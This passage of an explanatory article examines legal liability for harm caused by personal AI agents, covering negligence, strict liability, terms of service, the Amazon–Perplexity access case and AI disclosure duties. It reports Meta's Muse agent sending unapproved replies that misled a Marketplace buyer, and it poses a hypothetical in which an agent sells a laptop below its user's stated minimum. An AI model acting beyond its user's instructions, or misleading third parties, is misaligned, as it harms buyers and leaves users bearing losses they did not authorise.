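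Robb may have his own claim over the address. Under Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, consent is valid only if people can reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. He could argue that a prompt about replies did not meet that standard.

### Laws about harm from AI

Under California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that the law covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system.

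The law doesn't make anyone liable by itself. The person suing must still prove a case, and the defendant may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was more at fault. In the keyboard sale, neither Meta nor Robb, who had used Muse, could blame Muse as a defense, but Robb could still argue that he had no reason to expect "Yep I'm here!"

Courts may also hold the maker liable under agency law. According to PYMNTS, a court let discrimination claims go ahead against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. A human agent who wrongs someone on the job is personally liable, even if the employer is liable too. If a court similarly treated Meta as Robb's agent, the buyer could sue Meta without first showing that Robb had done anything wrong.

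Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A court may presume a likely defect if the technology is so complex that the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove one. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to avoid liability. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and older ones stay under the 1985 rules.

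The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If a defect made a personal agent delete someone's family photographs, the agent's maker could have to pay to recover them. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so it excludes nearly everything that went wrong in Toronto, including the low price, the disclosed address and the cost of the drive.

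It also leaves out free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Someone whose OpenClaw agent deletes their photographs may have no claim against the agent's maker, although a company that sold them the language model could still be liable if the model was defective.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people who had to prove that somebody was at fault, by making companies disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and by letting courts presume in some cases that the fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The buyer wouldn't have gained much from the law. An agent that sells keyboards is unlikely to count as high-risk, and for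 systems that aren't, the presumption would have applied only if a court thought the link between the fault and the output excessively difficult to prove. People whose claims the product directive doesn't cover must now rely on national law.

### Three ways to divide the loss

A court or legislature could hold the agent's maker liable only if the maker was careless (negligence), or whenever the agent causes a certain kind of harm (strict liability). It could instead hold the user liable for what the agent does, as an employer is liable for what an employee does (vicarious liability).

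Lawyers often judge negligence by a test from the American judge Learned Hand, who reasoned in 1947 that omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The imagined agent causes about 50 wasted trips in five million sales conversations a month. If each trip costs a buyer $40, the expected harm is $2,000 a month. Suppose that asking sellers to confirm every pickup would prevent all of this harm, and that every buyer entitled to compensation claims it.

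| Rule | If the check costs $1,000 a month | If the check costs $5,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The maker adds the check | No check, and buyers bear $2,000 |
| Strict liability for the maker | The maker adds the check | No check, and the maker pays $2,000 |
| Vicarious liability for the user | No check unless users press for it, and users pay $2,000 | No check, and users pay $2,000 |

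Negligence and strict liability lead the maker to take the same precautions here, but they differ in who bears the harm that isn't worth preventing. Strict liability puts that harm on the maker, which seems fairer because the maker profits from the agent and the buyers never chose it. Strict liability also spares buyers from proving what a careful maker would have done, which they can hardly know.

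Vicarious liability gives the weakest incentive to prevent harm. If each seller has 20 conversations a year, the expected cost is less than one cent per seller, so hardly anyone would change a setting because of it, and users can't redesign the product. It does make the liable person easy for the buyer to find. The legal basis is also uncertain, because an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits, and a program can't commit a wrong in law. A court would have to ask instead whether a human assistant would have been careless to send the same message.

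In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada justified vicarious liability partly by reasoning that an enterprise that introduces a risk into the community should pay for the harm that results. That reasoning fits Meta better than Robb. It would count more strongly against a seller who set up his agent to lie, but a court could hold that seller liable for his own fault.

The calculation assumes that buyers will claim compensation, which is its least realistic assumption. Few people sue over $40, so under any of these rules a maker might pay almost nothing unless many buyers could sue together or a regulator intervened.

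### What the terms of service leave to users

Makers also use contracts to divide losses with users. In its terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI told users to evaluate the software's output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. That advice is reasonable for a chatbot's essay, but a person who has an agent answer messages for him can't follow it, because the agent shares the output before he sees it. The same terms capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year, so the cap for a free product was $100.

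Such terms can limit what Robb recovers, but the buyer never agreed to them. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS reports, contracts between vendors and the businesses that use their AI likewise "do not bind consumers or regulators". Courts may also refuse to enforce terms against users. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada let a British Columbia woman bring a privacy case in her home province even though Facebook's terms required all disputes to be heard in California. Some judges stressed how little bargaining power an individual user has.

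### Whether the agent may use the account

Robb could connect Muse to Marketplace because Meta runs both. In other cases, one company often makes the agent and another runs the service, and they may disagree about whether the agent should be allowed to use it.

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. In March 2026 a judge granted an injunction against Perplexity, finding that the shopper's permission was not enough without Amazon's. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the injunction never took effect because appeal courts suspended it while Perplexity challenged it.

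The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the ruling depended heavily on how the software works. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the shopper was the one who accessed Amazon.

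McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges worried about exposing ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using an agent. They also kept the ruling narrow and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort. The court let its decision stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

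Treating the agent as a tool has a drawback for users, because its actions then count as theirs. A footnote in the ruling confirms that Amazon can still set rules for shoppers in its terms of service. Eric Goldman, on whose blog McCarthy was writing, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against shoppers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling covers only the hacking statutes and that claims for breach of terms may still be available.

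On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began to block Muse, with a popup telling shoppers that an "unauthorized AI agent" breached the conditions they had agreed to. The next day, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

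Muse may also have a weaker defence than Comet under the hacking law. It works on a computer in Meta's cloud, so a machine that Meta runs presumably contacts Amazon. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's, and Meta may not be able to show the same. Meta could still argue that the shopper is the one using the machine.

### The case for a right to delegate

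*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. This gives the agent no new right of its own. The paper compares the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, since blocking the relative would block the patient's own authority. It also compares the agent to a browser, since a website should treat users the same whichever browser they choose.

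Pattison and colleagues argue that a service can't justify forbidding agents on the same grounds as forbidding customers to lend their accounts to friends. The friend might otherwise have bought an account, whereas an AI agent was never going to be a customer. This argument works well for a newspaper subscription but less well for a service that depends on people being present, such as a support group, and they accept that such services may keep agents out.

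The proposed right would have two limits. First, agents would have to identify themselves, and services would have to disclose how they treat agents. Second, services could restrict agents to prevent concrete harms such as fraud, heavy server loads or invasions of other people's privacy, but only by the least restrictive means that works. Protecting a company's own agent from competition wouldn't justify a restriction, and lost advertising probably wouldn't either, because the law already lets people use ad blockers.

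Amazon's objections to Muse fall on both sides of that line. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use a password without seeing it, which answers part of the complaint about logins but not the one about identification. If Amazon is right about identification, Muse breaks one of the conditions that supporters of delegation themselves propose.

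Amazon also has commercial reasons. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion, and an agent that goes straight to a product may bypass the advertisements. The block was still in place in late November, but the companies were discussing a deal, and search results and advertising were among the main issues. That would be surprising if the dispute were only about security. But a shop may reasonably want to be paid for customers it spent money attracting, and Pattison and colleagues admit that they have no complete plan for how websites would earn money from visitors who never look at the page.

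Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to look for a middle way. If services can block any agent, users and makers invest too little in agents, because a service can wait until they have done the work and then demand a share or shut them out. If users can bring in any agent, its maker has too little reason to prevent harm to the service or to other people. Zhang and Xu would protect only certified agents, which must act with the user's permission, let the user withdraw it, keep records, and limit the data they take. Their simulations favor this arrangement, but the numbers used are illustrative and don't come from any real dispute.

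Certification could help someone like the Toronto buyer if it also tested how agents treat strangers. A service that distrusts an outside agent has some reason to protect its other customers from that agent. On Marketplace, Meta both ran the service and made the agent, so no separate company had a reason to question whether Muse should tell buyers that sellers were at home.

American law doesn't yet include a general right of this kind. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act in June 2026, which Pattison and colleagues regard as close to their own proposals. They also suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat secret blocking as deceptive. That approach wouldn't cover Amazon's popup, in which Amazon tells shoppers exactly what it is doing.

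### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would have mattered to the buyer. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person, but the message "Yes, still available" from Robb's account doesn't make it obvious.

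The duty to disclose the use of AI falls on the provider, which would be Meta. A notice that the buyer was chatting with AI would satisfy this duty, even if it left out whether Robb had confirmed the pickup. It is less clear how the duty applies when an agent drafts an email for its user to check and send, since the recipient is then arguably dealing with a person.

California has had a narrower law since 2019. It forbids using a bot to sell something with the intent to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about what it tells them. Robb would not have broken that law, because he intended no deception. Neither law was written specifically for personal agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal framework that was. Singapore released it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, not as a statute.

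### Where law and morality part

Suppose Robb tells Muse never to sell his laptop for less than $900, and Muse accepts $500 from a buyer who suspects nothing. Robb did what a careful person would do, and most people would blame Meta. A court might still hold him to the sale, because the buyer can't see his instructions, and buyers couldn't trust an agreed price if sellers could cancel whenever their software went against their instructions. Protecting the buyer in this way doesn't justify making Robb bear the loss in the end.

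He could try to recover the $400 from Meta. If Meta's terms had a cap like OpenAI's and a court enforced it, he would get $100 and lose the other $300 because of someone else's mistake. The buyer of the keyboard might get nothing from Meta, the company most at fault, even if it was careless in letting replies go out unapproved, because his loss was purely financial and Meta had promised him nothing.

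Lawmakers have shifted this kind of loss to companies before. If a thief uses a stolen credit card in the United States, federal law limits what the cardholder must pay to $50. The card company, which can improve security much more easily than the cardholder can, usually has to absorb the rest. But the limit doesn't cover purchases by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. A person who gives an AI agent their card and tells it to go shopping has probably given it that authority, so the limit may not apply to the agent's purchases.
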